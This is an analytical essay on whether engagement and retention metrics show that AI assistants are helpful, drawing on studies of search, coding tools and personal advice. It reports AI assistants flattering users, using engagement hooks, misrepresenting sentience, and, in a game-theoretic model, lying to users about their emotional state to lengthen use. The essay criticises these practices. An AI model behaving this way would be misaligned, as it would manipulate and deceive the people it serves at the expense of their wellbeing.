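An assistant's v is high if its replies are correct, relevant and candid. A high q is ambiguous, as the table showed. The assistant may be able to help with further tasks, or it may be taking ten exchanges to do a job that needs five.

Moreishness covers whatever makes people send another message that they wouldn't want to send on reflection. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a set of tests for undesirable behavior in AI, lists such "engagement hooks", including cliffhangers (where the assistant holds back information it could have given at once), unresolved threads that give the user a reason to return, and guilt-inducing lines such as "It's been so long". It makes a sensible exception for users who asked for a chatty companion, since chattiness may be part of v for them.

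Flattery can work similarly. *Engagement-Optimized Care* (2026), an interview study of people who turned to chatbots for emotional support, describes replies that affirm the user's view and end with an invitation to continue. Several participants called their chatbot a "yes-man", and one wished it would challenge them a little more. These participants saw the problem, yet at least one had been using the chatbot for months.

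*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) found that after a message expressing romantic interest, from either the user or the chatbot, the rest of the conversation was more than twice as long on average. Conversations also ran longer after the chatbot misrepresented its sentience. This is what we would expect if such messages made people want to keep talking. But people who are already deeply attached probably talk for longer and talk about love more, so the correlation doesn't show that the messages prolonged the conversations.

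W depends on the user's circumstances rather than on the assistant, but it can determine whether a session is good for them. Anwar and colleagues contrast a person who would otherwise be scrolling through bad news with a student who is putting off revising for an exam. The same pleasant half hour would benefit the first person but leave the student worse off.

### Where assistants differ from feeds

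A video feed can play the next item automatically, but an assistant usually waits for the user to type something. In an extension of their model, Kleinberg and colleagues treat being forced to choose in this way as an interruption that ends the impulsive self's control. Ordinary assistants should therefore be less moreish than feeds. Suggested follow-up questions weaken this protection because each is a preview that may tempt the user. If each of three suggestions independently has a 20% chance of tempting the user, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%.

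The model also treats items as independent draws with the same average value. This assumption is reasonable for a feed of short videos but wrong for most work with an assistant. A programmer may have nine useless exchanges about a bug before the tenth fixes it. Under the model, someone who gave up after the ninth would have received nine tenths of the benefit, when in fact they got none.

Much of the value also comes after the conversation ends. *Position* (2026), a paper arguing that developers should optimize language models for users' well-being, points out that emotional support can later shape a person's beliefs, decisions and reliance on the assistant. A single reply that persuades somebody to leave their job may matter more than a thousand others. The reflective self can hardly predict that value before opening the app.

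Finally, assistants can ask questions, which lengthens a conversation for reasons that have little to do with impulse. *Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025) compared an ordinary AI with one that asks for missing details, such as whether a rash itches. People using the second one gave the necessary details much more often, while people using the ordinary one were more likely to change the subject or stop earlier. Longer conversations are probably better here, because advice about a rash depends on the symptoms.

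*Modeling shopper interest broadness with entropy-driven dialogue policy* (2025) reports an A/B test on real customers in which a shopping assistant had longer conversations when it asked them more about what they wanted. Its developers had chosen conversation length as their measure of success. Purchases rose slightly, but not by a statistically significant amount. The questions may have helped people choose better products or just made shopping slower, and neither conversation length nor sales can show which.

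### More engagement through deception

A company can lengthen sessions by changing how valuable, lasting or moreish they are, but it could also increase use by lying. *Sweet Little Lies* (Pahuja, Guo and Syed, 2026) models an emotional support chatbot that knows whether the user needs support, while the user does not. The chatbot tells the user either "you are in a bad state" or "you are in a good state", and the user then decides whether to talk. The developer sets how often the chatbot lies, aiming for as many conversations as possible.

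Let s be the probability that the user needs support. The user thinks talking is worthwhile if s is above a threshold x. They get 1 − x for talking when they need support, x for staying away when they don't, and nothing for a wrong decision. If s is below x, the user won't talk unless a message changes their mind.

Take s = 0.3 and x = 0.6 over 100 evenings, so the user needs support on 30 of them. The developer's best policy is to have the chatbot say "you are in a bad state" truthfully on those 30 evenings and falsely on 20 of the 70 good ones. The user then hears this 50 times, and it is true 60% of the time, which is just enough to make talking worthwhile.

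| Chatbot | Evenings with a conversation | User's total benefit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 42 |
| Honest | 30 | 54 |
| Set to maximize engagement | 50 | 42 |

In general, deception raises the share of evenings with a conversation from 0 to s/x, while the user's expected benefit stays at (1−s)x, the same as with no chatbot. Pahuja and colleagues conclude that the chatbot can gain by deceiving without making the user worse off. They assume the user would ignore a chatbot that always tells the truth, but by their own payoffs the user should believe it and talk on the 30 bad evenings. The honest row of the table is based on the user doing so. The deceptive chatbot leaves the user 12 worse off than an honest one would.

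The user in this model knows how often the chatbot lies and correctly predicts what it is worth to them. This meets the condition that made return visits informative in Kleinberg's model, but it only keeps the user's net benefit from falling below zero. As with moreishness, the developer increases engagement until the user gains nothing overall from the chatbot.

A developer who compared the deceptive chatbot with no chatbot would find that it did no harm, even though it lied on 20 of the 70 good evenings. The payoffs leave out any distress from being falsely told that one is in a bad state. A chatbot built purely to maximize engagement would lie less to a user who wanted to be 90% sure before talking, on only about 3 of the 70 good evenings, so it would look much more honest to a skeptic.

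## Search, coding and other tasks whose results users can check

The chatbot in that model can lie because the user has no way to find out whether they needed support. But a programmer who asks an assistant for code can run it and see within seconds whether it works. If it crashes, praise for the programmer's idea won't hide the problem. Likewise, someone who asks which platform a train leaves from will find out whether the answer was right when they get there.

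Engagement metrics should be most informative for tasks whose results users can check. In the earlier invented example, retention rose for 60 in 100 candid versions and 30 in 100 flattering ones, so a rise doubled the odds that a version was candid. If users can see the failures, retention would rise for perhaps only 10 in 100 flattering versions, and a rise would multiply those odds by six.

This applies only to flattery that hides bad work. An assistant can write excellent code and still agree with every bad plan it is given. Someone who wants to build their own payment system, when they would do better to buy one, may get one that runs perfectly, and they will probably use the assistant again. Their return is good evidence that the assistant is competent, but weak evidence that it would have advised them to drop the plan.

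### More searches from worse results

Search engines had problems with engagement metrics long before AI assistants existed. *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, 2012) describes an A/B test at Bing in which a bug showed some users very poor results. Distinct queries per user rose by over 10%, and revenue per user by over 30%. Bing's executives wanted a larger share of all searches and more revenue per search, so the broken version looked like a great success by the company's own measures.

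People searched more because their first attempt had failed, and they clicked on more ads because the ads looked relevant by comparison. Similarly, the "slower" assistant in the earlier table needs twice as many exchanges to deliver the same value. Kohavi and colleagues compare the search case to a shop that raises its prices, which brings in more money until the customers go elsewhere.

To find a better measure, they split the monthly number of queries into three parts:

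queries = users × sessions per user × queries per session

The number of queries a search engine receives equals the number of users multiplied by sessions per user and queries per session, where a session ends after 30 minutes without activity. The number of users can't help to compare two versions in an A/B test, because the test's design fixes how many users are in each group. Queries per session should fall as search improves, provided that people are completing their tasks, but a fall can also mean that they gave up. Kohavi and colleagues reasoned that satisfied users come back more often, and sessions per user became a key part of how Bing judged its experiments.

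Suppose users average 10 visits a month and 2 queries per visit, or 20 queries in total. A bug raises queries per visit to 2.3 but puts users off slightly, so they average only 9.6 visits. Total queries rise by 10% to about 22, so a company that looked only at that total would keep the bug, even though sessions per user fell by 4%.

A 4% fall in visits is harder to detect than a 10% rise in queries. Kohavi and colleagues found that for several of Bing's key metrics, running a test for longer did not narrow the margin of error. A company can therefore choose the right measure and still be unable to detect a change in it, which may be one reason companies use faster measures instead.

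Even a simple count can be misleading. In another Bing test, engineers added code that slightly delayed each click on a result. The delay gave users' browsers more time to report each click before the next page loaded, so the number of recorded clicks went up even though users weren't clicking more.

### When leaving at once is a success

A person who searches for the weather in New York and reads the forecast at the top of the results page has no reason to click on anything. A search that ends without a click is called "abandoned", and search companies generally treated abandonment as a bad sign. Li, Huffman and Tokuda (2009), in *Good Abandonment in Mobile and PC Internet Search*, called it "good abandonment" when the results page gives the user what they need.

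The three Google researchers sampled 3,600 queries that users in the United States, Japan and China had abandoned, meaning that they neither clicked nor searched again for 24 hours. The researchers first judged from each query alone whether an ideal results page could have answered it. In the United States, they thought such a page could have answered 55% of abandoned queries on phones and 32% on computers. The lowest figure was 19%, for computers in Japan. They then looked at the pages Google returned and judged that these had clearly or possibly answered 70% of the answerable queries on phones and 56% on computers. Roughly a third of abandoned searches on phones and a seventh on computers may therefore have succeeded. These figures rest on the researchers' guesses about what users wanted, which the logs don't show.

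Microsoft's *Leaving So Soon?* (2012) asked searchers why they had left, sometimes as they were leaving. Satisfaction was a common reason, but in one case in five the reason was unrelated to whether they were satisfied. The record is the same whether someone leaves because they found the answer or because their bus arrived.

Assistants are designed to answer directly, so a short conversation normally ends in good abandonment, with the user leaving because the answer met their need. In *Learning to Account for Good Abandonment in Search Success Metrics*, Khabsa, Crook and colleagues (2016) call good abandonment hard to predict. It may be somewhat easier to predict with assistants, because people write to them in sentences and often complain when an answer is wrong. A user who rephrases a question probably didn't get what they needed. But silence is still ambiguous, because people also leave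 without complaint when they believe a wrong answer.

### Accepted code and code that stays

Coding assistants provide better evidence of helpfulness because their developers can track what happens to the code. Programmers usually accept a suggestion within seconds, before running anything, so some companies also measure survival, the share of accepted code that remains after a set time. They can also count repeated requests and requests that express dissatisfaction, and check whether the programmer still uses the tool a month later.

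Ziegler and colleagues compared several of these measures in *Productivity Assessment of Neural Code Completion* (2022). They matched usage records from GitHub Copilot, which suggests code as the programmer types, with 2,631 survey responses about how productive its users felt. Acceptance rate predicted the answers better than survival after either 30 seconds or ten minutes. Its correlation with the answers was 0.24, so it explained about 6% of the variation in how productive users felt.

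Survival might still be a better guide than acceptance to whether the code was useful, because the survey measured how productive people felt. A programmer probably feels productive when they accept a neat suggestion, even if they rewrite it ten minutes later.

An assistant's acceptance rate can also rise because it makes fewer suggestions. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, reported in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (2025) that a new version of its autocomplete made 21% fewer suggestions and had a 28% higher acceptance rate. The number of accepted suggestions therefore hardly changed (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). Programmers got about the same amount of code they wanted with fewer interruptions, which is a real improvement but a smaller one than readers might infer from the 28% figure.

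Cursor used surviving code as its measure in another A/B test, described in *Improving agent with semantic search* (2025). Some users had an agent that could search a project by meaning as well as by exact text. Its code was 0.3% more likely to remain in the project, and 2.6% more likely in projects with at least 1,000 files. Users whose agent lacked the feature made 2.2% more dissatisfied follow-up requests. The effects are small, but many requests don't require searching. The effect was larger in big projects, where finding the right file is harder, as we would expect if the feature helped.

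Whether programmers keep an assistant's code is an imperfect measure of how helpful it was. Bad code can stay in place because nobody has read it, and a useful first draft counts as a failure if the programmer replaces every line.

Trials that time people at work measure productivity more directly. Peng and colleagues (2023) found that programmers with Copilot finished a small web server 56% faster. Google's *How much does AI impact development speed?* (2024) randomly assigned 96 of the company's engineers to work with or without AI features on a more realistic task, and those with AI were about 21% faster. Both trials gave everyone the same task, which makes the comparison fair, but those tasks may not resemble programmers' usual work on projects they already know well.

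### Slower developers who thought they were faster

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tested AI on the real work of experienced programmers. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) studied 16 developers who had worked on their projects for an average of five years. The developers listed 246 tasks they wanted to do anyway, such as fixing bugs, and for nearly every task a simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI. When they could, they mostly used Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the best models of early 2025.

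Before starting, the developers predicted that AI would cut the time they needed by 24%. Afterwards, they estimated that AI had cut their time by 20%, but they had actually taken 19% longer with it. Outside experts in economics and machine learning had predicted reductions of 39% and 38%, respectively.

Although these developers check their work for a living, they were very wrong because they did each task only once and had to guess how long it would have taken without AI. Running the code showed them only whether it worked. Their mistake was mainly about time, since other developers usually reviewed the finished code and the projects had high standards.

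The usage figures didn't show the slowdown either. Developers accepted less than 44% of what the AI generated, which suggests some wasted effort, but 69% of them kept using Cursor after the study, although only 44% had used it before. They may have kept it because they wrongly believed it saved them time. They may also have found the work less tiring, which a programmer could reasonably prefer even if the work took longer. In that case, retention would reflect a real benefit, though not the one the developers reported.

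An average slowdown is also compatible with AI saving time on many of the tasks. Lijo's *Counting the Bandages* (2026) reanalyzed METR's data and found a slowdown of 19% or 24%, depending on the averaging method. Because nobody did the same task both with and without AI, the share of tasks on which AI saved time could be anywhere from 3% to 82%. Developers who remember AI saving them time on a particular task may therefore be right.

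### METR's newer estimates

The 2025 result applies to tools that programmers have since replaced. In August 2025, METR began a second trial of newer tools with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. Becker, Rush and colleagues reported the results in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (2026) but called them an unreliable signal of AI's current effect.

| Developers | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
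|---|---|---|
| Original trial, early 2025 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Returning developers, from August 2025 | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| New developers, from August 2025 | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

Both of the newer intervals include no change. METR nevertheless thinks that AI was probably speeding developers up by early 2026, and by more than these figures, because the people and tasks that gained most from AI were missing. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks for the same reason. One avoided submitting work that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made people less willing to accept the restriction.

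Refusing paid work rather than giving up a tool is about the strongest form of engagement. But developers in the first trial also believed, wrongly, that AI was saving them time. We can't tell from the later refusals whether developers were right this time, and those refusals removed much of the evidence needed to find out.

METR (2026) also surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April. The median respondent said that AI made them three times as fast but made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on the question. METR's own staff gave lower estimates than any other group, perhaps because they knew about the first trial. Respondents said they would give up a median of 29% of their salary to keep their AI tools for a month. METR considers this weak evidence, since nobody had to pay and employers receive much of the benefit.

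The gap between speed and value arises partly because AI changes which tasks people take on. A researcher might have an assistant build an elaborate chart in ten minutes and save a day of work by hand, but without AI they wouldn't have made the chart. Amy Deng, who examined 5,305 transcripts of coding sessions for METR (2026), therefore treats the time saved on AI-assisted tasks as a soft upper limit on the true gain.

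The latest trial avoids the problem by giving everyone the same task. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), published in November, participants had eight hours to speed up a program that trains an AI model. METR randomly assigned them either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. This is good evidence that newer models help more on work of this kind. The trial had no group working without AI, so its result can't be compared directly with the 19% slowdown.

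### When retention more than doubled

Improving an assistant on tasks whose results users can check should bring people back. The Chinese technology company Alibaba runs an assistant that answers questions about sports statistics, schedules and trades. In *Sports Agent* (2026), Chen, Lin and colleagues describe how they improved the assistant between June and September 2026. Its score for factual correctness on a fixed set of 500 questions, judged by an AI model, rose from 75.8 to 86.3 out of 100. The average wait for an answer fell from 26.4 to 15.5 seconds.

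Use of the assistant rose much more. Seven-day retention in October was 2.39 times its level in July, before the upgrade. The share of users active on at least three days was 2.27 times as high, and users asked 1.36 times as many questions each.

The difference between July and October may reflect the basketball season as well as better answers. The assistant's users ask a lot about basketball, and July falls between seasons. During the break, 32% of questions were about trades and other player moves. Once the regular season began, that share fell to under 4%, and questions about schedules, predictions and game analysis rose from 8% to 20%. Fans with a game to follow every few days have a reason to return even if the assistant is mediocre. Chen and colleagues say that they can't attribute the whole difference to the upgrade.

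The comparison can't separate the upgrade's effect on retention from the season's. The upgrade would account for the full factor of 2.39 if the season had no effect, but for a factor of only about 1.2 if the season alone would have doubled retention.

The company's retention measure may add to the problem because it counts people who return exactly seven days after their first recorded visit, which would favor months with a regular weekly game. The product was new in July, when many users were probably only curious. By October some of them had left, and if the count restarts each period, loyal users from the summer would appear as new users who came back. The company withheld the underlying percentages, so retention may have risen from 2% to about 5% or from 20% to about 48%.

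Alibaba could have isolated the effect of the upgrade by keeping a random half of users on the old version in October. Another team at the company ran a test of this kind on an update to a shopping assistant that answers questions about photographs (Hu, Xu and colleagues, 2026, *SkillChain*). The test group had about 80,000 daily users. After one week of testing and another week of follow-up, the share who returned within seven days was 1.61 percentage points higher than with the previous version. This result is much less striking but more trustworthy, because both groups were shopping in the same weeks. However, it shows only that the update brought people back, which may be because the assistant found what they wanted or because it showed them more products.

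### What makes a task checkable

Sports statistics have right answers, but users may not check them. The sports assistant once credited the basketball player Kobe Bryant with 920 regular-season wins, when the correct number was 836. Because 920 sounds plausible, a fan who only wanted to win an argument has no reason to look it up. Users learn from mistakes that they soon discover without checking, such as the wrong kick-off time for a match that evening.

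The result also has to meet a standard that doesn't depend on how pleased the user is. A program's running time is one such standard, as in METR's latest trial. Automated tests are another, but they may be incomplete. METR's *Notes* summarize a March 2026 study of code that AI agents wrote to solve problems from a standard benchmark. All of it passed the automated tests, but the projects' maintainers would have rejected about half. A beginner who sees the tests pass may reasonably think the job is done and come back satisfied.

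For engagement to track helpfulness, the person who decides whether to keep using an assistant must also deal with its mistakes. At work, colleagues often deal with them instead. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) uses records from 718 companies to compare those that adopted AI coding tools earlier with those that adopted them later or not at all. After companies adopted agents, their engineers produced 30% more lines of code and submitted 23% more pieces of work for review. The number of finished tasks didn't rise significantly, and the data rule out an increase of more than 12%. Reviews took longer, and reviewers sent more of the code back for changes. An engineer who counts only the time spent writing code will see a gain, even if the extra time colleagues spend on reviews offsets much of it.

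In Lijo's model, a worker can check a draft written by an assistant. If the draft contains an error, finding it takes κ minutes on average and fixing it takes R minutes. A missed error wastes c minutes later. If a share q of drafts contain an error, the first minute of checking has about a q/κ chance of finding one, which would save c − R minutes. Checking is therefore worthwhile only if q is greater than κ/(c − R).

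With κ = 5, R = 10 and c = 600, this threshold is about 0.85%. If 5% of the assistant's drafts contain an error, a worker who would lose all 600 minutes to an uncaught error should spend about nine minutes checking each draft, and will miss errors in 0.85% of them. If the worker would lose only 60 of those minutes and colleagues would lose the rest, the threshold rises to 5/50, or 10%. Checking is then not worth the worker's time, so all of the errors get through and colleagues lose an average of 27 minutes per draft.

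Misplaced trust has a similar effect, because a worker who thinks errors are rare will check less. Lijo tested this with an AI model as the reviewer, so the result may not carry over to people. When the instructions understated the error rate by a factor of ten, the reviewer missed a wrong figure in 22.5% of documents, compared with none when it was given the true rate. An assistant that sounds overconfident could therefore save its user time on every draft, and the user would have good reason to keep using it until someone returned a draft because of an error.

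## Personal advice, where users prefer agreement

When an assistant makes a mistake in a report, a colleague may eventually send the report back, but nobody does this with bad advice about a quarrel. Suppose a man asks an assistant whether he was right to walk out of his sister's birthday dinner. The assistant hears only his side and tells him he was. He doesn't apologize, and his sister stops calling, which he takes as further proof that she is unreasonable. He never finds out what would have happened if he had phoned her the next morning, so he has no reason to blame the advice.

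He also enjoyed hearing that he was right. A simple inequality shows when this pleasure can make users prefer worse advice. Let B be how much more a candid answer would benefit the user than a flattering one, P how much more pleasant the flattering answer is, and w the share of the extra benefit that the user notices. The user prefers the candid assistant if

wB > P

If B = 3 and P = 1, a user has to notice more than a third of the benefit to prefer the candid assistant. A programmer whose code crashes notices nearly all of it, but the brother notices none, so he prefers the flattering assistant no matter how much better the candid advice is. If most people who ask for personal advice are like him, flattering versions will raise retention more often than candid ones, and a rise in retention should make a developer more suspicious that the new version flatters users.

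Some people act on this kind of advice. *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다* (Lee, 2026) describes a South Korean government survey in which 449 of 1,019 recent users of generative AI had used it for mental health or counseling. Of those 449, 17.8%, or about 80 people, said they had followed its advice in a major decision, such as resigning from a job or ending a relationship. The survey didn't measure how those decisions turned out.

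### What agreement does to a quarrel

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, first measured how often AI models take the user's side when other people wouldn't. They used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. In every post they chose, the forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong. Eleven models, including GPT-4o, sided with the poster 51% of the time on average. These models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may behave differently.

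The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined having written one of four such posts, without knowing the forum's verdict, and read a reply that approved or disapproved of what they had done. In the third, participants recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it for eight turns with an approving or disapproving chatbot. Everyone then rated how right they had been and how willing they were to make amends, for example by apologizing. The table compares people who received approval with people who received disapproval.

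| Experiment | Participants | Belief that they were right | Willingness to make amends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, warm or machine-like reply | 804 | 62% higher | 28% lower |
| Imagined conflict, reply labeled as human or AI | 801 | 43% higher | 21% lower |
| Own conflict, live chat | 800 | 25% higher | 10% lower |

The effects were smallest for people's own conflicts. Willingness to make amends averaged roughly 4.4 on a seven-point scale after the approving chatbot and 4.9 after the disapproving one. Participants' letters to the other person differed more clearly. After the disapproving chatbot, 75% apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50% after the approving one. This may be partly because the approving replies mentioned the other person's point of view less often.

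Participants nevertheless rated the approving replies 9–15% higher in quality, placed more trust in the assistant that wrote them, and were about 13% more inclined to return to it with similar questions. A company that relied on any of these ratings would have chosen the assistant that made people less willing to apologize.

Asking users whether the assistant is fair wouldn't solve the problem, because participants often described the approving chatbot as "objective", "fair" or "honest". PsyPost's *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are better than average* describes experiments in which people likewise tended to see agreeable chatbots as unbiased and disagreeable ones as highly biased. Distrust of AI didn't protect people either, since Cheng and colleagues found that a reply labeled as coming from an AI influenced participants about as much as the same reply labeled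 as human, even though they trusted it less.

In the live chats, nobody established who was in the wrong. Cheng and colleagues explained in their 2025 preprint, which covered two of the three experiments and 1,604 people, that they had deliberately asked for ambiguous, low-stakes conflicts. Some participants had probably behaved well. For them, the disapproving chatbot gave the worse advice, and being less willing to apologize was no loss. The imagined conflicts don't have this problem, because forum users had already judged who was wrong, but the participants had nothing at stake in them.

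### Liking agreement or disliking criticism

Cheng and colleagues compared approval with disapproval, so their results don't show whether people enjoy flattery or just resent criticism. If users just resent criticism, a company can keep them with a tactful, candid assistant, but tact may not be enough if they prefer flattery even to an impartial answer.

Lee describes an experiment by Hall and Hart, published in October 2026, in which 438 people each discussed a relationship problem with a chatbot that affirmed their views, one that challenged them, or a popular model with no special instructions. People enjoyed the affirming chatbot more than the challenging one and were keener to use it again. Those who talked to the challenging chatbot felt they had learned more, wrote longer answers and explained their thinking in more depth.

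A company that measured engagement by the number of words users typed would therefore have picked the challenging chatbot, while one that asked users whether they would come back would have picked the affirming one. The longer answers may reflect deeper thought, as Hall and Hart believe, but people also write more when they are defending themselves. Participants felt they had learned something, but that doesn't show they handled the relationship better afterward.

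The ordinary chatbot had much the same effects as the affirming one. Lee takes this to mean that popular chatbots already lean toward agreement. That is plausible given how often the models in Cheng's tests sided with the user, but we would see the same pattern if people liked affirming and impartial chatbots equally and disliked only the ones that challenged them.

Separating these explanations requires a chatbot that is known to be impartial. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) built one for five studies with 3,075 people. All their chatbots used GPT-4o. The sycophantic version was instructed to support the user's views. For the neutral version, the model wrote a reply without such instructions, and a second pass removed any remaining validating language. A challenging version pointed out flaws in the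 user's reasoning.

In the study that tested preferences most directly, 500 people described a personal situation and had a short conversation about it with sycophantic, neutral and challenging versions of an AI assistant, in random order and without labels. They then chose the one they would most want to keep talking to, and 54.6% chose the sycophantic version. The published test statistic implies that the other 227 people split 125 to 102 between the neutral and challenging versions. Most people therefore preferred agreement to impartiality, which a dislike of criticism alone can't explain.

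People who chose the sycophantic version were especially likely to say that it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, but they were no more likely than the others to say that their choice gave the most useful advice. People who chose the challenging version more often said that its advice was the most objective. A company that recorded only the choices would not learn that users had picked the more popular version for reasons other than its advice.

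In an additional study of 1,099 people, Ibrahim and colleagues found that after one conversation with the sycophantic chatbot, people blamed the other person no more, and considered that person's perspective no less, than after one with the neutral chatbot. So part of the difference that Cheng and colleagues measured may have come from disapproval making people more contrite, rather than approval making them more stubborn.

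### Competing with friends

The other studies in the series looked at what people get from agreement and how it affects their relationships. In the first, 228 people rated how important different kinds of support would be from an AI or from someone close to them. They wanted understanding and reassurance much more from people, but valued practical advice about equally from both. In the second, 391 people discussed a personal situation with the sycophantic or the neutral chatbot. They found the sycophantic one no more informative, but more understanding and reassuring, which is the kind of support people in the first study wanted mainly from those close to them.

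This seems to have made talking to friends and family slightly less appealing. In the third study, 592 people had one of these conversations and then thought about discussing the same problem with a friend, partner or relative. Those who had used the sycophantic chatbot expected it to take more effort to make that person understand them, and felt more strongly that they had already talked about the problem enough.

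The largest study randomly assigned 1,364 people to the sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to none, for three weeks. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations about unwise personal choices they had made or were considering, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. The researchers chose these topics because uncritical support is most likely to do harm in such cases.

By the end of the study, people with the sycophantic chatbot were almost as inclined to ask it for personal advice as to ask friends and family. Their satisfaction with their real social interactions averaged 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for people with the neutral chatbot, although both groups spent about as much time with others. Ibrahim and colleagues think satisfaction was lower because people compared the chatbot with the people in their lives. People with the neutral chatbot felt 0.56 points less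 understood by it than by the people in their lives, but with the sycophantic chatbot the gap was 0.13 points. Differences in this gap statistically accounted for about 41% of the effect on satisfaction. The evidence for this explanation is weaker than the evidence for the effect, because the researchers randomly assigned the chatbots but not the gap.

In the inequality above, flattery attracts users because it is pleasant. These results suggest that it may also make the alternatives less attractive. If a user starts to find conversations with friends unsatisfying, they have more reason to return to the assistant even if it hasn't improved, and a company would record those visits as a success.

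The trial doesn't show whether flattery alone would have brought more people back. The researchers paid a bonus for completing all the sessions, and dropout rates were similar for the three chatbots. Cheng's participants, and Hall and Hart's, only said what they would do. None of these experiments measured unpaid return visits.

### Reasons to respect the preference

The harms in the three-week trial were small. A random person from the sycophantic group would be less satisfied with their social life than a random person from the neutral group about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if the chatbot made no difference. Satisfaction was an exploratory measure, one of many outcomes the researchers examined. The sycophantic chatbot had no detectable effect on how understood people felt by others, their willingness to admit they might be wrong, or their emotional well-being. Its effects would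 probably be smaller still with ordinary topics, but they might grow over a longer period or with an assistant that, unlike this one, remembers the user between sessions. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that even small effects matter when hundreds of millions of people use assistants.

Feeling understood may also be a benefit in itself. A widow who talks to an assistant about her husband may want comfort, and there may be no hard truth she needs to hear. She could endorse that conversation on reflection, which would make the assistant helpful by any reasonable definition. People in the three-week trial felt better after talking to the sycophantic chatbot than after talking to the others. But they did not get the wider benefits that usually come with feeling understood by another person, such as being more open to other views.

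Some of the agreement that people chose was probably also justified. Ibrahim and colleagues instructed their sycophantic chatbot to support any view the user held, and some of the 500 people in the choice study must have had sensible views about their own problems. Telling such a person "you're right" is good advice, and a neutral assistant that avoids saying so is less helpful. The 54.6% therefore includes some people who preferred the better answer.

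Almost half of the participants chose another version, and a company that gave everyone the most popular one would override their preferences. An A/B test can hide this because it usually reports an average across all users. If six in ten users come back more often and four in ten come back slightly less, the average rises and the company launches the flattering version.

Some users find flattery unpleasant. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana, 2026) studied 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from ChatGPT's largest Reddit community. Users had devised their own ways to test the assistant for flattery. One person who was starting a company suggested bad business ideas on purpose and found that ChatGPT supported them all. Others pretended to be someone else, asked the same question with a different slant, or asked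 a rival such as Claude. Many complained that the praise wasted their time. For these users P is negative, so flattery drives them away even if they never notice any benefit from candor.

It is hard to say how common such people are, because Noshin and colleagues searched for posts using words related to flattery and so mostly found people who had already noticed it. The same discussions included people dealing with trauma or isolation who had sought out an affirming assistant. Indiscriminate warmth may be riskiest for them. The University of Oxford's *Friendly AI chatbots make more mistakes and tell people what they want* (2026) warns that warmer chatbots validate false beliefs more often, particularly when users reveal that they are vulnerable.

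Experiments on trust give mixed results. Noshin and colleagues cite one in which sycophancy lowered trust when the chatbot was also very friendly, because users thought it was insincere or manipulative. Cheng and colleagues found that approval raised trust overall, but raised belief in the assistant's integrity less when the reply was warm and human-like in style. Users may be suspicious of praise from an overly friendly assistant. If so, the most profitable flattery might be agreement in a neutral tone, which would also be the hardest to notice.

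People's stated preferences also differ from their choices. In a survey described in Tech and Social Cohesion's *Designed to Agree*, respondents said they wanted chatbots to challenge and correct them more. This may be what they prefer on reflection but abandon when offered a pleasant answer, or it may just be what they think a sensible person should say.

### What would settle the question

It matters whether people come back to feel understood or to be agreed with, because an assistant can offer understanding without agreement. It could tell the brother that the dinner sounds miserable and his hurt makes sense, then ask how his sister might describe the evening. None of the experiments by Cheng, Hall and Hart, or Ibrahim tested a chatbot built to be both warmly validating and candid. Ibrahim's neutral chatbot comes closest, but the second pass removed reassuring language along with agreement.

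Such an assistant might keep its users. In the experiments that PsyPost describes, people enjoyed the sycophantic chatbot mainly because it validated them, whereas their views became more extreme mainly because it presented one-sided facts. So someone might enjoy a conversation just as much if the chatbot validated their feelings and gave them both sides. In Mountain View Voice's *Overly agreeable AI models shown to harm people's judgment* (2026), Myra Cheng says the much harder problem is to reduce sycophancy while keeping AI models useful. Disagreeing more often isn't enough to solve that problem.

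A company could randomly assign some users a warm, candid assistant and others a sycophantic one, without paying anyone to return. If both groups came back equally often, that would mean users mainly want understanding and candor loses the company few users. If the sycophantic group came back more, that would mean agreement itself attracts them, and the higher retention would be a reason to worry about the assistant's character.

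That would still leave open whether users who return for agreement are making a mistake. One way to find out is to show the brother the assistant's reply to his sister's account of the same dinner. If it told her that she was right too, he would know that its support was no evidence about who had behaved badly. If he then stopped asking it about quarrels, his earlier visits would have depended on a false belief. If he kept going back because he likes having someone on his side, his visits would be better evidence that he values the comfort, though he might still not have called his sister.

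## How the evidence changes over weeks and months of use

Most of the experiments on flattery recorded what people preferred after one conversation. A flattering assistant could do well on that test and still lose its users within a few months, once the compliments become predictable and some of the advice goes wrong. Turley's preference for three-month retention relies on similar reasoning, that people who still use the assistant after three months should have found out whether it solves their problems.

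Novelty can wear off over months of use, so that an assistant that was fun in the first week becomes ordinary. Users can also learn how useful the assistant is as slow results come in, such as a tax refund or a rejected application. They may also grow attached to the assistant or get into the habit of opening it. The loss of novelty and what users learn make a return after several months better evidence of benefit than an early return, but attachment and habit make it worse evidence.

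One more term lets the inequality for personal advice, wB > P, cover all of these. Fading novelty lowers P, the extra pleasure of flattery, and learning raises w, the share of candor's extra benefit B that the user notices. If the user also becomes attached to the flattering assistant, that adds a further pull, A, and the user prefers the candid one only if

wB > P + A

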